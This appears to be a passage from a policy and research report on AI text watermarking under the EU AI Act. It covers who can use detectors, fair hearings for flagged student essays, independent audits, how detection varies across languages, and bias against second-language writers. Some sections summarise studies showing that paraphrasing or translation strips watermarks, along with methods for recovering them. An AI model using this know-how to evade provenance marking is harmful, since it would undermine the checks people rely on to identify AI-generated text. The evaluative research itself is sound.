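| Google | No public or self-service tool for Gemini's text | No public terms | Images, video and audio |

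OpenAI's terms are narrower than the Code's list. They exclude all other applications from the programme, which seems to rule out a newspaper checking a leaked memo or a university panel investigating a student. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it must widen its terms or admit such users another way. Business customers who switch on OpenAI's watermark do not automatically get the detector, and without it they cannot confirm that their own text is marked.

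Anthropic watermarks text worldwide, but the only civil society groups it lists as eligible to use its detector are in the EU. A campaign group in Nairobi may receive watermarked propaganda and have no clear right to test it. Location has restricted access before. Google DeepMind warned in its *SynthID Detector onboarding form*, which journalists used to apply for an earlier version of Google's detector, that Google might be unable to support institutions in some countries for legal reasons.

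When Google launched its SynthID detector in 2025, it promised text detection within weeks in a footnote to *SynthID Detector*. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the detector is now available to everyone, but only for images, video and audio.

A discussion on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, shows how this affects small companies. The developer of an EU-based game asked whether text from Gemini's API was watermarked. Someone replied that it was not, then corrected this and said that it was. The developer had no way to test either answer. The provider of a WhatsApp assistant for Spanish restaurants asked the same question, and also how outsiders could detect the mark. By November, someone had answered on Google's behalf that text support was in development, with no release date. Under the Guidelines, a company that relies on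 someone else's detector remains responsible for ensuring that it complies, so these developers were responsible for a detector they could not use.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists the interface languages of its text detector on its help page. The Code requires an interface that suits its audience and results that people can easily understand. This could be read as including their language, but the Code does not mention translation. An organisation approved to use an API can build its own software around it, so a Slovak fact-checking group could display the result in Slovak, but it would first have to get its application approved and work through the technical documentation.

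### From a flag to a decision

Suppose a history course allows AI for proofreading but not drafting, and the university finds Claude's watermark in a 900-word essay. The university should test the essay exactly as submitted, then again without quotations, and ask for the signed result that the European Commission's Code entitles it to. It has to keep the original file, because the fingerprint in that result matches only the exact text tested and the provider must delete the essay straight after the test.

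Before anyone contacts the student, someone who understands the detector should explain the result in plain language. They should give the length of the text, the score, the threshold, and how often the detector flags similar human writing. They should also say how many essays the university tested, because more tests produce more false flags.

The university then needs evidence of what Claude did. The file history supports the student if it shows the argument developing over two weeks. It supports the allegation if all 900 words appear at once, although she may have written them in another program. Her notes and chats with Claude may settle the matter.

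At a hearing, the student should be able to challenge both the result and its interpretation, so she needs the signed result, the tested text and the explanation well in advance. Running the same detector again would catch a mix-up of files but not a fault in the detector, because the same text would get the same score. The provider could run a better test by also scoring the essay with 9,999 other randomly chosen keys. If she wrote the essay without Claude, the real key would have the same chance as any other of giving the highest score, about 1 in 10,000. This would hold even for repetitive writing, and the provider would not have to reveal its key.

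The panel has to decide whether the student broke the course's rule, not whether the watermark is real. She may have asked for proofreading and got back rewritten sentences, in which case the panel must decide whether the rule covers rewriting she did not ask for. Its written decision should state what facts besides the watermark support its finding.

An appeal should go to people who took no part in the first decision and who can review the facts as well as whether the panel followed its procedure. They need the original file, the signed result and advice from someone independent of both the university and the provider. The university should delay any penalty until the appeal is decided.

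### What a reviewer needs to see

Human review adds little if the reviewer sees only "watermark detected". OpenAI's detector reports whether it found a watermark, but not how much of the text the model wrote. Without a score, the reviewer can't tell a text just above the threshold from one far above it. The Code suggests different levels of detail for different users. A panel deciding on a student's degree should get the most detailed result available, together with the essay, the error rates for similar texts and the student's evidence.

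Reviewers also need enough time and the authority to reject a flag. A panel that hears 60 cases in two hours has two minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read the essay. Universities should record how often panels reject flags. If a panel has upheld 300 in a row under a rule that allows some AI use, an outsider should check whether it is examining the cases or just approving the scores.

### Transparency that readers cannot see

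Marking is meant to help people distinguish AI-generated text from other text, but readers cannot see the mark. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, an invisible mark is not enough to tell chatbot users that they are talking to an AI.

Article 50(5) of the AI Act requires that people be told content is AI-generated by the time they are first exposed to it. For watermarked text, the Guidelines define first exposure as the moment when someone decides to check the text's origin and opens the detector. A reader therefore learns of the watermark only after thinking to check for it, and even then may not have access to the detector.

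Defenders of marking can reply that platforms could check text and show readers a notice. The Code encourages providers to build detection into platforms, and the Guidelines name platforms and search engines among those who should benefit from it. This would be the most direct way to make watermarks useful to ordinary readers, who would not each need access to a detector.

It would work poorly for short posts, however. Even at a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, a platform that checks 10 million human-written posts a day would put false notices on 300 of them. A notice that says "Written by AI" would also be wrong for a post that a person wrote and a model heavily edited, while "An AI tool probably processed some of this text" would be accurate but not very informative.

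Nemecek and colleagues consider false confidence the strongest objection to relying on watermarks. They cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without a warning. They respond that the problem comes from unaudited watermarks and that providers should have to disclose how their systems fail. This only partly answers the objection, because few people reading a post will have read the provider's documentation, and even a perfectly audited detector would miss text from models without a watermark.

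### When editorial control replaces a label

Visible labels reach readers directly, but a text on public affairs does not need one if someone has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Both conditions must be met, and naming an editor is not enough if nobody exercises any control over the text.

Under the European Commission's Code, media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that names the person or organisation responsible and describes the staff and procedures for review. They do not have to document the review of each text, which protects editorial independence but makes individual claims hard to check. The policy can still reveal an implausible arrangement. For example, two editors who each work eight hours a day and together publish 400 AI-written articles in that time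 have less than two and a half minutes for each.

The exemption matters because the labelling duty covers a wide range of subjects. These include politics, justice, public health, consumer safety and scientific developments open to public debate, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The firm also advises companies to review their contracts with agencies and distributors so that whoever makes the decisions has the duty to label. For instance, a hospital that hires an agency to write about vaccines should settle who will check the final text.

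The exemption doesn't fit well with the Code's stated purpose for labels, which is to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Review may make an AI-written article more accurate, but it doesn't change the article's origin. The exemption makes more sense as a rule about accountability, because readers have someone to hold responsible for mistakes. Readers who want to know how an article was written will still have to ask the publisher.

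### Auditing a detector with a secret key

The Code relies mainly on providers to test their own detectors. Providers may involve independent experts and must give supervisory authorities documents and access on a reasoned request, but the Code does not require regular outside audits. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this allows symbolic compliance, in which a company announces a watermark but nobody can tell whether it works well enough. They want common technical standards, independent audits and penalties for companies that fail them.

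Their own tests support the case for independent measurement. They used SynthID-Text with Gemma 2, an open Google model, and set the threshold for a false-positive rate of about 1%. The detector found the watermark in 86.6% of 500 passages of up to 200 tokens. They then had a second model paraphrase 250 watermarked passages, and the detector found the watermark in less than 7% of the paraphrases. They could run these tests because both the model and the watermarking software are public. For Gemini or Claude, they would need the provider's cooperation.

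An auditor can test a detector without seeing the key by submitting texts of known origin and recording the results. The test requires watermarked text from the live product, unwatermarked text for comparison, and many checks. If a detector flags none of 3,000 unwatermarked texts, the auditor can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is at most about 0.1%. Nemecek and colleagues recommend separate results for different kinds of text, because an average can hide weak performance on one of them. Testing ten kinds this way takes 30,000 checks.

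The auditor also needs to know that the detector being tested is the one people use. Before the audit, a provider could publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its key and settings, which would commit the provider to them without revealing them. It could then use a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't disclose the information behind it, to show that the detector meets the certified threshold. Neither technique shows that the watermark survives ordinary editing, so the auditor still has to test that.

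Even a good test can miss problems if companies know it in advance. Nemecek and colleagues point to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed a fixed laboratory test for years until outsiders measured their emissions on the road. Watermark auditors should therefore collect some text through ordinary customer accounts and vary the prompts and edits they use.

Under one proposal, private laboratories would do the testing and a public body, such as the US standards agency NIST, would certify the results, as already happens with encryption products. For sensitive uses such as education and elections, the organisation deploying the system would pay for the audit, which spares developers of open models the cost. But a laboratory that depends on fees has a reason to please its customers, so the public body would need to check its work.

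For these uses, they propose that a detector should find at least 90% of watermarked texts after editing, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. For the most critical uses, they propose 95% and 0.1%. SynthID-Text fell well short of the lower standard in their tests. A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for disciplinary cases, so the 0.1% limit would be a better minimum standard for universities, even if it meant missing more AI-written essays.

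The proposed scorecard covers robustness, error rates, privacy and access for auditors, but not what an institution does after a detector flags a text. A university could use a certified detector and still punish students without a fair hearing. To guard against this, it could have someone outside the university review a sample of closed cases each year, including those in which the panel rejected the flag.

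## How detection and text quality vary with the language of the text

Detection rates and false positive rates can differ between languages even when the key, model and threshold are the same. Researchers have linked these differences to how many tokens it takes to write a text in each language, how much choice the model has at each token, and how reliably the model stays in the requested language.

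### Tokens, choice and the requested language

A tokenizer is software that splits text into tokens. Developers build it from a large sample of text, and strings of letters that are frequent in that sample become single tokens. Much of the sample is English, so most common English words are single tokens. Words in many other languages are split into several tokens, which in Tamil or Bengali can be smaller than one written character. Tokenizer fertility is the number of tokens it takes to express a given sentence in a particular language.

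*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for a text in Italian as for the same text in English, and 2.6 times as many in Bulgarian. With the same tokenizer, the educational page *Tokenization Across Languages* counts 26 tokens for a sentence about blue towels in English, 34 in Spanish, 84 in Arabic and 209 in Tamil. The Tamil sentence alone would pass the 200-token length at which the EU's Code of Practice starts to require a watermark, while an English text would need eight such sentences.

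Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap for some languages. According to Microsoft, GPT-4o's tokenizer cut the average length of Malayalam samples from 4,775 tokens to 957, but it shortened Kashmiri samples by only 38% and Manipuri samples not at all.

More tokens do not necessarily make a watermark easier to detect. If "The museum will be closed on Monday because of rain" takes ten tokens, then at the ratio for Italian, "Lunedì il museo resterà chiuso a causa della pioggia" takes 16, and the software makes six more watermarked draws. But if the tokenizer splits "pioggia" (rain) into "piog" and "gia", the key can influence only the first piece, because the second is almost certain to follow.

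Assume that the model has a real choice at six tokens in either version of the sentence, and that a green-list watermark makes 80% of those tokens green. Twenty such sentences take 200 tokens in English, about 136 of them green, which gives a z of 5.1. In Italian they take 320 tokens, about 196 of them green. Both texts have 36 more green tokens than chance would produce, but the longer text has more chance variation, so its z is only 4.0. If the extra Italian tokens offered as much choice as the English ones, z would rise to 6.4. If the test is limited to 200 tokens per text, only 12 or 13 of the Italian sentences fit and their z falls to 3.2, while the English z stays at 5.1.

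The same reasoning applies to Gumbel sampling. Its detector adds up a score for each token, and the total for unmarked text of T tokens averages T, with a standard deviation of √T. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, restates a proof that the total for watermarked text averages at least T + 0.645H, where H is the total entropy of the text. Splitting words into more tokens raises T, and therefore the chance variation, but it does not raise H, because the model is still choosing among the same words.

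Models also differ in how well they stay in one language. A model asked to continue a Turkish text may switch to English partway through, or mix the two. Switching changes which tokens the model chooses from, and it leaves English text in any sample later used to set the detection threshold for Turkish.

### Six schemes in eleven languages

*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest comparison across languages. It covers English, Dutch, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Nemecek and Ayday, who carried it out with four colleagues, were among the researchers who had called for independent audits of watermarks.

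Three of the six schemes, KGW, Unigram and X-SIR, use green lists. KGW is the original scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Unigram uses the same green list at every position in every text. X-SIR gives words with the same meaning in different languages the same colour, so that the watermark might survive translation. The other three schemes, SynthID-Text, DIP and EXPEdit, aim to leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average. DIP uses the key to shuffle the vocabulary, and EXPEdit replaces the random draw with a keyed stream of numbers.

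The researchers ran every scheme on three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (Mistral-NeMo-12B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B). They used a base version of each, which only continues a text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to answer requests as a chatbot does. The base models continued professional translations of the same sentences, so the content was the same across languages. The tuned models answered prompts that native speakers had written in their own languages.

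For each combination of language, scheme, model and setting, the researchers generated 500 pairs of texts, each pair containing a watermarked and an unwatermarked text from the same prompt. This produced 198,000 pairs in total, with each text at most 200 tokens long. They then set one detection threshold for all eleven languages, so that 1% of the pooled unwatermarked texts would be falsely flagged. A provider with a single worldwide detector would work in much the same way. The table gives the average detection rate over the eleven languages, in percent.

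| Scheme | Mistral, base | Gemma, base | Qwen, base | Mistral, tuned | Gemma, tuned | Qwen, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 90.5 | 60.2 | 94.1 |
| KGW | 99.2 | 96.9 | 96.5 | 62.6 | 38.9 | 68.9 |
| EXPEdit | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 57.7 | 22.5 | 49.6 |
| DIP | 97.5 | 96.3 | 93.1 | 45.5 | 19.6 | 51.3 |
| Unigram | 86.8 | 0.0 | 89.8 | 31.1 | 3.7 | 54.6 |
| X-SIR | 78.4 | 76.6 | 21.5 | 26.6 | 8.1 | 4.3 |

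With base models, SynthID-Text had a detection rate of at least 99.0% in every language. Rates differed more between languages with tuned models, which are closer to the chatbots people use. The lowest were 78.2% for French on Mistral, 79.2% for Hindi on Qwen and 42.2% for Vietnamese on Gemma. On Gemma, ten of the eleven languages had rates below four-fifths of the highest, a gap that US employment guidelines treat as a warning sign of discrimination. Detection rates for the other schemes fell much further, and 16 of the 18 averages for tuned models were below 70%.

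Nemecek and colleagues attribute the fall to the tuned models' higher entropy, which they say brought the scores of marked and unmarked texts closer together. That is hard to accept, because the bound in *TextSeal* implies that more entropy should make a watermark easier to detect. Dathathri and colleagues had pointed out that training on human feedback can narrow a model's choices, which would explain the fall better. The two settings also used different prompts, and the texts from the tuned version of Mistral averaged 168 tokens, compared with 197 from the base version.

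### A missing watermark or a misplaced threshold

When a detector misses most watermarked texts in a language, the watermark may be too weak, or the threshold may be too high even though watermarked texts score clearly higher than unmarked ones. Nemecek and colleagues distinguish these cases using AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every watermarked text scores higher than every unmarked one.

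Unigram on the base version of Gemma had a detection rate of zero in all eleven languages, even though its AUC of 0.986 showed that the watermark was present. Almost no text could reach the shared threshold. With a separate threshold for each language, detection rose to at least 95% in nine languages but stayed at zero in Hindi and Vietnamese. The failures were caused by unmarked text in the wrong language, some of which happened to score very high and raised the thresholds. Setting the shared threshold using only texts in the requested language lowered it from 14.1 to 4.5 and raised average detection to 98.7%.

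X-SIR on the base version of Qwen had a similar AUC, 0.978, but its detection rate at the shared threshold varied widely by language. It caught 82% of watermarked texts in Hindi, 17% in English and 5% in Portuguese. Removing texts in the wrong language did not help, so the differences came from the scheme itself. Separate thresholds for each language raised detection in Portuguese to 96% and lowered it in Hindi to 53%. Detection in Hindi had been high partly because the shared threshold, though too high for other languages, was too low for Hindi at the chosen error rate.

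For most tuned models, separate thresholds hardly helped. Detection with KGW on Mistral rose from 62.6% to 63.2%, and with SynthID-Text on Gemma it fell from 60.2% to 59.7%. The researchers nevertheless call the fall in the tuned setting mostly a calibration problem, because the AUC stayed above 0.5 in 197 of 198 cases. The exception was Japanese text from Gemma with EXPEdit, at 0.462. But an AUC above 0.5 only means that detection is better than chance. The AUC for KGW on Gemma dropped from 0.997 to 0.900 between the two settings, so the watermark had become weaker, and no threshold can fully make up for that.

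A shared threshold can also distribute false positives unevenly across languages. In the audit, a 1% false positive rate means 55 false positives in each group of 5,500 unmarked texts. If all 55 were in the same language, the false positive rate for that language would be 11%, although the overall rate would still be 1%.

The language with the most false positives depends on the watermarking scheme. Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured false positive rates on 500 texts in each of four languages. At a threshold of z = 4, Unigram wrongly flagged 1.0% of unmarked texts in English, 3.0% in Arabic, 4.6% in Indonesian and 12.4% in Chinese, while KGW wrongly flagged at most 0.6% in any of the four. At its published threshold, X-SIR wrongly flagged 29.8% in English, the highest of the four, and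 3.4% in Chinese.

Very frequent tokens are one reason for such errors. Mohamed and Gubri (2025), in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, found that a single token made up 21.5% of their Tamil texts with the tokenizer of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. If this token is on a fixed green list that covers half the vocabulary, about 61% of the tokens in an unwatermarked Tamil text will be green. The average z will then be 3.0 for a 200-token text and 4.3 for a 400-token text. If the token is red, scores shift down by the same amount, and the detector misses watermarked texts instead.

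The remedy is to replace γ in the formula for z with the share of green tokens that human writers of the language produce. Mohamed and Gubri measured this share for each language and key on 500 human-written texts. In the example, γ becomes 0.61, and the average z of unmarked Tamil text returns to zero.

### Which languages do worst

In the audit, the language with the weakest detection varied by scheme and model. With KGW, the detection rate was lowest for French on the tuned version of Mistral and for Portuguese on the tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen. With EXPEdit on the tuned version of Mistral, it was lowest for English, at 24%. A provider therefore can't assume that detection will work well in a language because it did with another scheme or model.

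Nemecek and colleagues also asked whether related languages had similar detection rates. They measured inequality among the eleven detection rates as half the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). This index splits exactly into inequality between language families and inequality within them. Excluding cases with almost no inequality, differences between families accounted for an average of 89.4% of the total with base models and 88.1% with tuned ones.

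Chance alone would produce a between-family share of about 70%, so these shares are less impressive than they sound. The chance figure is high because six of the eight families in the audit contain a single language, and any difference between two such languages counts as a difference between families. To allow for this, the researchers tried all 4,620 ways of assigning the languages to families of the same sizes. For base models, only ten gave a share as high as the real one. The result for tuned models was weaker but still statistically significant.

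Language family thus seems to matter, but only two families had more than one member, Germanic (English and Dutch) and Romance (French, Spanish and Portuguese). Turkish was the only Turkic language, and Hindi the only Indic one. One extreme result, for X-SIR on the tuned version of Qwen, came entirely from Hindi, where detection was 42%, compared with at most 2% in every other language. Script explained less than family did. A division into Latin and non-Latin scripts passed the chance test in only one of 18 cases with tuned models.

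The researchers looked for causes by comparing detection with four properties of each language. With base models, how often a model stayed in the requested language accounted for 41% to 60% of the variation in detection for KGW, SynthID-Text and DIP. They reason that a model with a poor command of a language has fewer usable choices. For SynthID-Text, however, detection varied only between 99.0% and 100%. Much of the pattern may also come from a single case, the base version of Qwen in Turkish. It stayed in Turkish only 57% of the time, the lowest rate for any language and base model, and had the lowest detection rate for all three schemes. With tuned models, the relationship disappeared for every scheme except X-SIR.

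Watermarking can make a model stray from the requested language. The tuned version of Mistral answered Arabic prompts in Arabic 68% of the time without a watermark and about 52% with one, averaged over the six schemes. Qwen's rate fell by 15 percentage points in Arabic and 13.5 in Turkish. For an Arabic speaker, an answer partly in English is a much more obvious flaw than a substituted synonym.

### Damage to the text

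Nemecek and colleagues measured quality in three ways. MAUVE compares the whole set of watermarked texts with the unmarked set and gives a score of 1 if the sets are indistinguishable. BERTScore compares the meaning of each watermarked text with that of its unmarked counterpart. The third measure uses another language model to check whether the watermark made the text more or less predictable.

English never scored lowest on any of the three measures, with any scheme or model. Arabic, Hindi, Turkish, Vietnamese and Japanese each scored lowest at least four times. The detection gaps followed language families more than chance would explain, but the quality gaps did not.

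SynthID-Text and EXPEdit, which are supposed to preserve the model's probabilities, moved the text furthest from its unmarked version. With base models, SynthID-Text averaged MAUVE scores between 0.10 and 0.19, while DIP scored 0.93 or more. With tuned models, SynthID-Text's scores rose to 0.72 on Mistral, 0.99 on Gemma and 0.83 on Qwen, but its score for Arabic on Mistral was still only 0.07. Detection was weakest on Gemma, where the MAUVE score was nearly perfect, as one would expect if the watermark had little room to change the text.

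These scores don't show that readers would find the text worse. MAUVE compares 500 texts written with one key, so it can pick up the loss of variety that Google acknowledges in its supplement. A person reading a single answer might not notice it. The predictability measure counts any change as a loss, even if the text becomes more fluent.

Human judgements are more reassuring. Sander and colleagues collected 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages for their own watermark, a variant of Gumbel sampling that alternates between two keys, and found no perceptible difference in quality. They tested a different scheme from SynthID-Text, and we can infer little about Hindi from their result if the problem appears mainly there, but human ratings measure readability better than MAUVE does.

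Al Ghanim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge and got a different order of languages. The judge rated text with KGW as good as or better than the unmarked version in 47% of English cases, 56% of Arabic ones and 57% of Chinese ones. However, it declared a tie in 26% of the Chinese comparisons and only 5% of the English ones, so it may have been worse at telling Chinese texts apart. They also used different models for different languages, so the results are hard to compare directly. Coherence suffered most in all four languages, and the judge often flagged repetition and a mix of characters from several languages.

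Tokenizer fertility may explain part of the quality gap for green-list schemes. In the museum example, the software boosts green tokens 16 times in the Italian sentence and 10 times in the English one, so it has more chances to distort the Italian wording. In the audit, fertility alone accounted for up to 39% of the variation in MAUVE for these schemes with base models, and up to 56% of the variation in predictability with tuned models. Fertility did not explain the MAUVE scores of SynthID-Text.

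A stronger watermark may also distort meaning more in some languages. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes tests in which a Llama model watermarked Wikipedia paragraphs by rephrasing them. The Spanish, French and Russian texts lost more of their original meaning than the English ones at the same strength of detection. All the texts had between 400 and 600 tokens, so length does not explain the difference. The model was trained mostly on English, which may have left it with fewer good alternatives in the other languages. But the software that scored the meaning may be more accurate in English, in which case the real gap is smaller.

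One way to reduce such differences is to adapt the watermark to each language's grammar. In *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) use a text collection to estimate how freely one part of speech can follow another. Their scheme uses more tournament rounds where the grammar leaves more freedom. In tests on six languages, it reached a detection AUC of 0.996 and changed the predictability of the text less than the eight schemes compared with it.

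### How far the audit's results apply

The audit covers models of at most 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. It does not include Claude or Gemini, so its figures for SynthID-Text are only indirect evidence about the watermarks in those products. All eleven languages it tests have relatively large amounts of digital text. It omits Swahili, Bengali and 19 of the EU's 24 official languages, including Maltese.

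A pilot with the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen supported neither of Nemecek and colleagues' expectations about larger models. They expected smaller detection gaps, because larger models keep to the requested language more reliably, but the lowest detection rate for KGW fell from 88.0%, in Turkish, to 79.4%, in Dutch, and the lowest rate for SynthID-Text barely changed. They also expected quality gaps to remain, because a larger model with the same tokenizer still needs the same number of tokens. Average quality rose in the pilot, and the MAUVE score of SynthID-Text went from 0.18 to 0.39. The pilot covered three schemes and only the base model, so it does not show what happens in large chatbots.

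### Text translated after the model wrote it

Everything so far concerns text that a model wrote directly in the language tested. Translating the text afterwards damages the watermark much more, because it replaces nearly all the tokens. The detector then computes its seeds from the translated tokens, so they are unrelated to the seeds that guided the model's original choices. If a translator that adds no watermark turns an English text with 64% green tokens into Tamil, the new tokens will be green about as often as in unwatermarked Tamil text. Some traces may survive in names, numbers and other strings that the translator copies.

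He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested three watermarking methods on two models and reported in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* that translation could reduce the AUC to the level of random guessing. Al Ghanim and colleagues found the same pattern. Before translation, KGW's detection rate was 99.8% for their watermarked English texts and 97.4% for the Arabic ones. Its AUC was 0.55 after translation from Arabic into English, and Unigram's was 0.57 after translation in either direction.

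He and colleagues proposed X-SIR as a defence. It gives words with the same meaning, such as "house", "maison" and "casa", the same colour, so a word should keep its colour when translated. This works only if the words are whole tokens in the tokenizer's vocabulary, because the scheme can't match pieces of words by meaning. Mohamed and Gubri found that as few as 0.13% of the Hebrew words in their dictionary were whole tokens. Across three models, the watermark survived translation better in languages with more whole-word tokens.

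When X-SIR was extended to 17 languages and watermarked English texts were translated into each of them, the AUC averaged 0.79 for languages with rich dictionaries, such as French and German, and 0.69 for a group with the smallest dictionaries, which included Bengali, Hebrew and Tamil. Tamil had the lowest AUC, at 0.56. Adding a language to the dictionary did not reliably help. In a separate test with the five languages that X-SIR originally supported, removing the target language from the dictionary raised the AUC about as often as it lowered it.

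*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) proposes a newer scheme that also relies on meaning, but computes it with two additional models instead of a dictionary. It had the highest detection rates after translation in the paper's own tests. Such schemes require a provider to run extra software with every answer, and Sander and colleagues left them out of their comparison because they are harder to deploy. *SAEMark* avoids changing token choices by generating several finished texts and keeping one whose features match the key, so the model has to generate several times as much text.

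### Recovering the watermark by translating back

STEAM, a method by Mohamed and Gubri, changes the detector and leaves the watermark as it was. It translates a suspect text into other languages and tests each version. If someone translated a watermarked English article into Bengali, translating it back into English will restore many of the original words in their original order, and so part of the watermark's pattern.

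The original language is unknown at detection, and STEAM supports 133 candidates. Testing them all would be slow, so STEAM starts with three at random, uses similarities in grammar and sound between languages to predict which others are likely to score well, and stops after 20. The result is the highest z-score after the correction for each language's usual share of green tokens. As with testing a text against 20 keys, taking the highest of 20 scores makes a chance match more likely, so the threshold has to be set using unmarked texts that went through the same search.

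The table shows detection rates in percent, at a false-positive rate of 1%, for English texts from the model Aya-23 8B after translation into six of the 17 languages.

| Translated into | KGW | X-SIR | KGW with STEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 22.4 | 14.9 | 58.2 |
| Dutch | 29.0 | 21.3 | 61.2 |
| Japanese | 11.4 | 10.3 | 49.8 |
| Hindi | 12.0 | 5.6 | 64.4 |
| Bengali | 6.8 | 5.5 | 60.4 |
| Tamil | 8.2 | 4.9 | 50.4 |

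Without STEAM, detection fell the most for Bengali and Tamil, and a watermarked English article was about three times as likely to be detectable after translation into French as into Bengali. However, the ranking of languages depends on the model. With a small Llama model, Tamil had the highest AUC of all 17 languages for plain KGW, and Hebrew had the lowest.

Although X-SIR was designed to survive translation, it had a lower detection rate than plain KGW in all 17 languages. The comparison is not quite fair because Mohamed and Gubri used a boost of δ = 1 for X-SIR, following its original settings, and δ = 2 for KGW. X-SIR did have the higher AUC in most of the languages, including French and Dutch.

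STEAM improved detection in every language tested and nearly closed the gap between languages. It also worked when the detector used a different translation service from the one that had produced the text. With Aya-23, it still recovered part of the watermark when the original language was missing from its list of languages, because a related language can substitute for it. Twenty translations cost about six US cents with one commercial model and nothing with the free version of Google Translate.

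Even so, STEAM missed between a third and a little over half of the translated texts, depending on the language. After a second translation, its average AUC fell from about 0.98 to 0.88. It also did worse on longer texts, although watermarks are usually easier to detect in longer texts. In French, it caught 88% of the shortest third of the texts and 32% of the longest third. Mohamed and Gubri do not explain this drop. STEAM does not address paraphrasing within one language.

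The published tests of STEAM start from English text with a green-list watermark, so they don't show how much of a SynthID-Text watermark it would recover. In Google's experiments, SynthID-Text computed each seed from the four preceding tokens, so a back-translation has to reproduce five tokens in a row for the last one to count as evidence. If each token had a 70% chance of matching the original, independently of the others, about 49% of tokens would still count with a one-token seed, but only 17% with a four-token seed.

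## How permitted AI help exposes people writing in a second language

Suppose a course allows students to have AI correct their grammar, and a detector finds Claude's watermark in an essay that a student wrote herself and then had corrected. The detection is correct, because Claude chose some of the words. If the university still treats the essay as a breach of the rules, the flag is wrongful, but it is not a false positive, which is a flag on a text that has no watermark.

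A stricter threshold reduces false positives, but it gives much less protection against wrongful flags, because those depend on what the course allows.

*Watermark in the Classroom* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the main study of this problem, counts a "false positive" whenever the detector flags a student who followed the course's rule, even if the watermark is real. Its false positives in corrected essays are therefore mostly wrongful flags of real watermarks, with a few chance matches.

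### How often a grammar check sets off the detector

Xie and colleagues took 8,884 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 385 essays by British and American students who were native speakers, all 250 to 400 words long. Two small open models, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, edited the essays, applying two kinds of watermark as they did so, Gumbel sampling and a green list.

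The models worked from seven instructions. The mildest was to correct only spelling and grammar and leave the wording and style alone. Five others were to fix awkward sentences, make paragraphs clearer, repair the logic, improve readability or smooth the transitions. A teacher might allow any of these six. The seventh, which represented a serious breach, was to expand the student's text into a complete essay.

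One test used 200 TOEFL essays on whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation. The researchers set the detector's threshold so that it should flag 5% of texts written without AI. It flagged 8 of the original essays (4%), but 51 (25.5%) after Phi-4-mini, using Gumbel sampling, had corrected their grammar. With only 200 essays, the true rate after correction could be anywhere from about 20% to 32%.

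The 4% is no more than chance would produce, so second-language writers' English does not set off the detector by itself. The increase comes entirely from AI help that the course allowed.

### Why second-language essays carry stronger marks

The more mistakes an essay contains, the more wording a model has to choose when correcting it, and the watermark key can influence each choice. The model copies a correct sentence such as "I agree with this statement" unchanged. But if a student writes "Peoples which knows many subject has more chance for find job", the model could write "have a better chance of finding a job", "have more chances to find work" or several other versions.

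Xie and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how many words and word pairs each essay shared with its corrected version. Given the same grammar instruction, the model changed the TOEFL essays more than the native speakers' essays and left stronger watermarks in them.

The amount of text the model changes can have a large effect on the score. In a 400-token essay, again assuming that 80% of the tokens the model changes are green, a green-list watermark gives an average z of 0.6 if the model changes 5% of the tokens. If it changes 20%, the average z is 2.4, above the 5% threshold of 1.64. Two students could get these different scores even if they gave the same instruction and accepted every correction.

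In *Silent Discrimination*, the abstract of a related project on 1,500 TOEFL essays, Xie calls such marks "digital accents". The comparison is good, except that these marks appear only when a watermarked model has helped, whereas a spoken accent is always there.

Testing more of the student's work may make things worse for her. If the first flag was a chance match, a second essay will probably not be flagged. But if AI grammar corrections caused it, her next essay will probably need similar corrections and carry a similar watermark. A panel might then treat the second flag as confirmation of cheating, although both flags have the same innocent cause.

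### Comparing essays edited under the same rule

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose comparing a new essay with other essays that received the permitted kind of help, instead of with essays written without AI. They use a statistical method called conformal prediction.

The teacher first collects past essays by students who followed the rule. Essays from before ChatGPT will also do, if the teacher has a model edit them in the permitted way. The detector then gives each essay a p-value, and a lower p-value means a stronger watermark. When a new essay arrives with a p-value of s, the teacher calculates

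u = (1 + number of past essays with a p-value of s or lower) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of past essays. With 99 past essays, of which three have a watermark at least as strong as the new one, u is 4/100, or 4%. A teacher who accepts a 5% error rate would flag the essay.

If the new essay comes from the same kind of student and assignment as the past ones, and its writer followed the rule, the chance of a flag is at most 5%. This is true for any distribution of scores. For small seminars that set different assignments each year, the researchers use a version that gives every past assignment the same total weight, however many essays it has.

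The guarantee doesn't hold if most of the past essays are by native speakers and the new one is not. A watermark that is rare among native speakers' corrected essays may be common among corrected second-language essays. The teacher could compare the new essay only with second-language essays, but would need at least 19 of them to be able to flag anyone at the 5% level. With only five, the lowest possible value of u is 1/6, or 17%.

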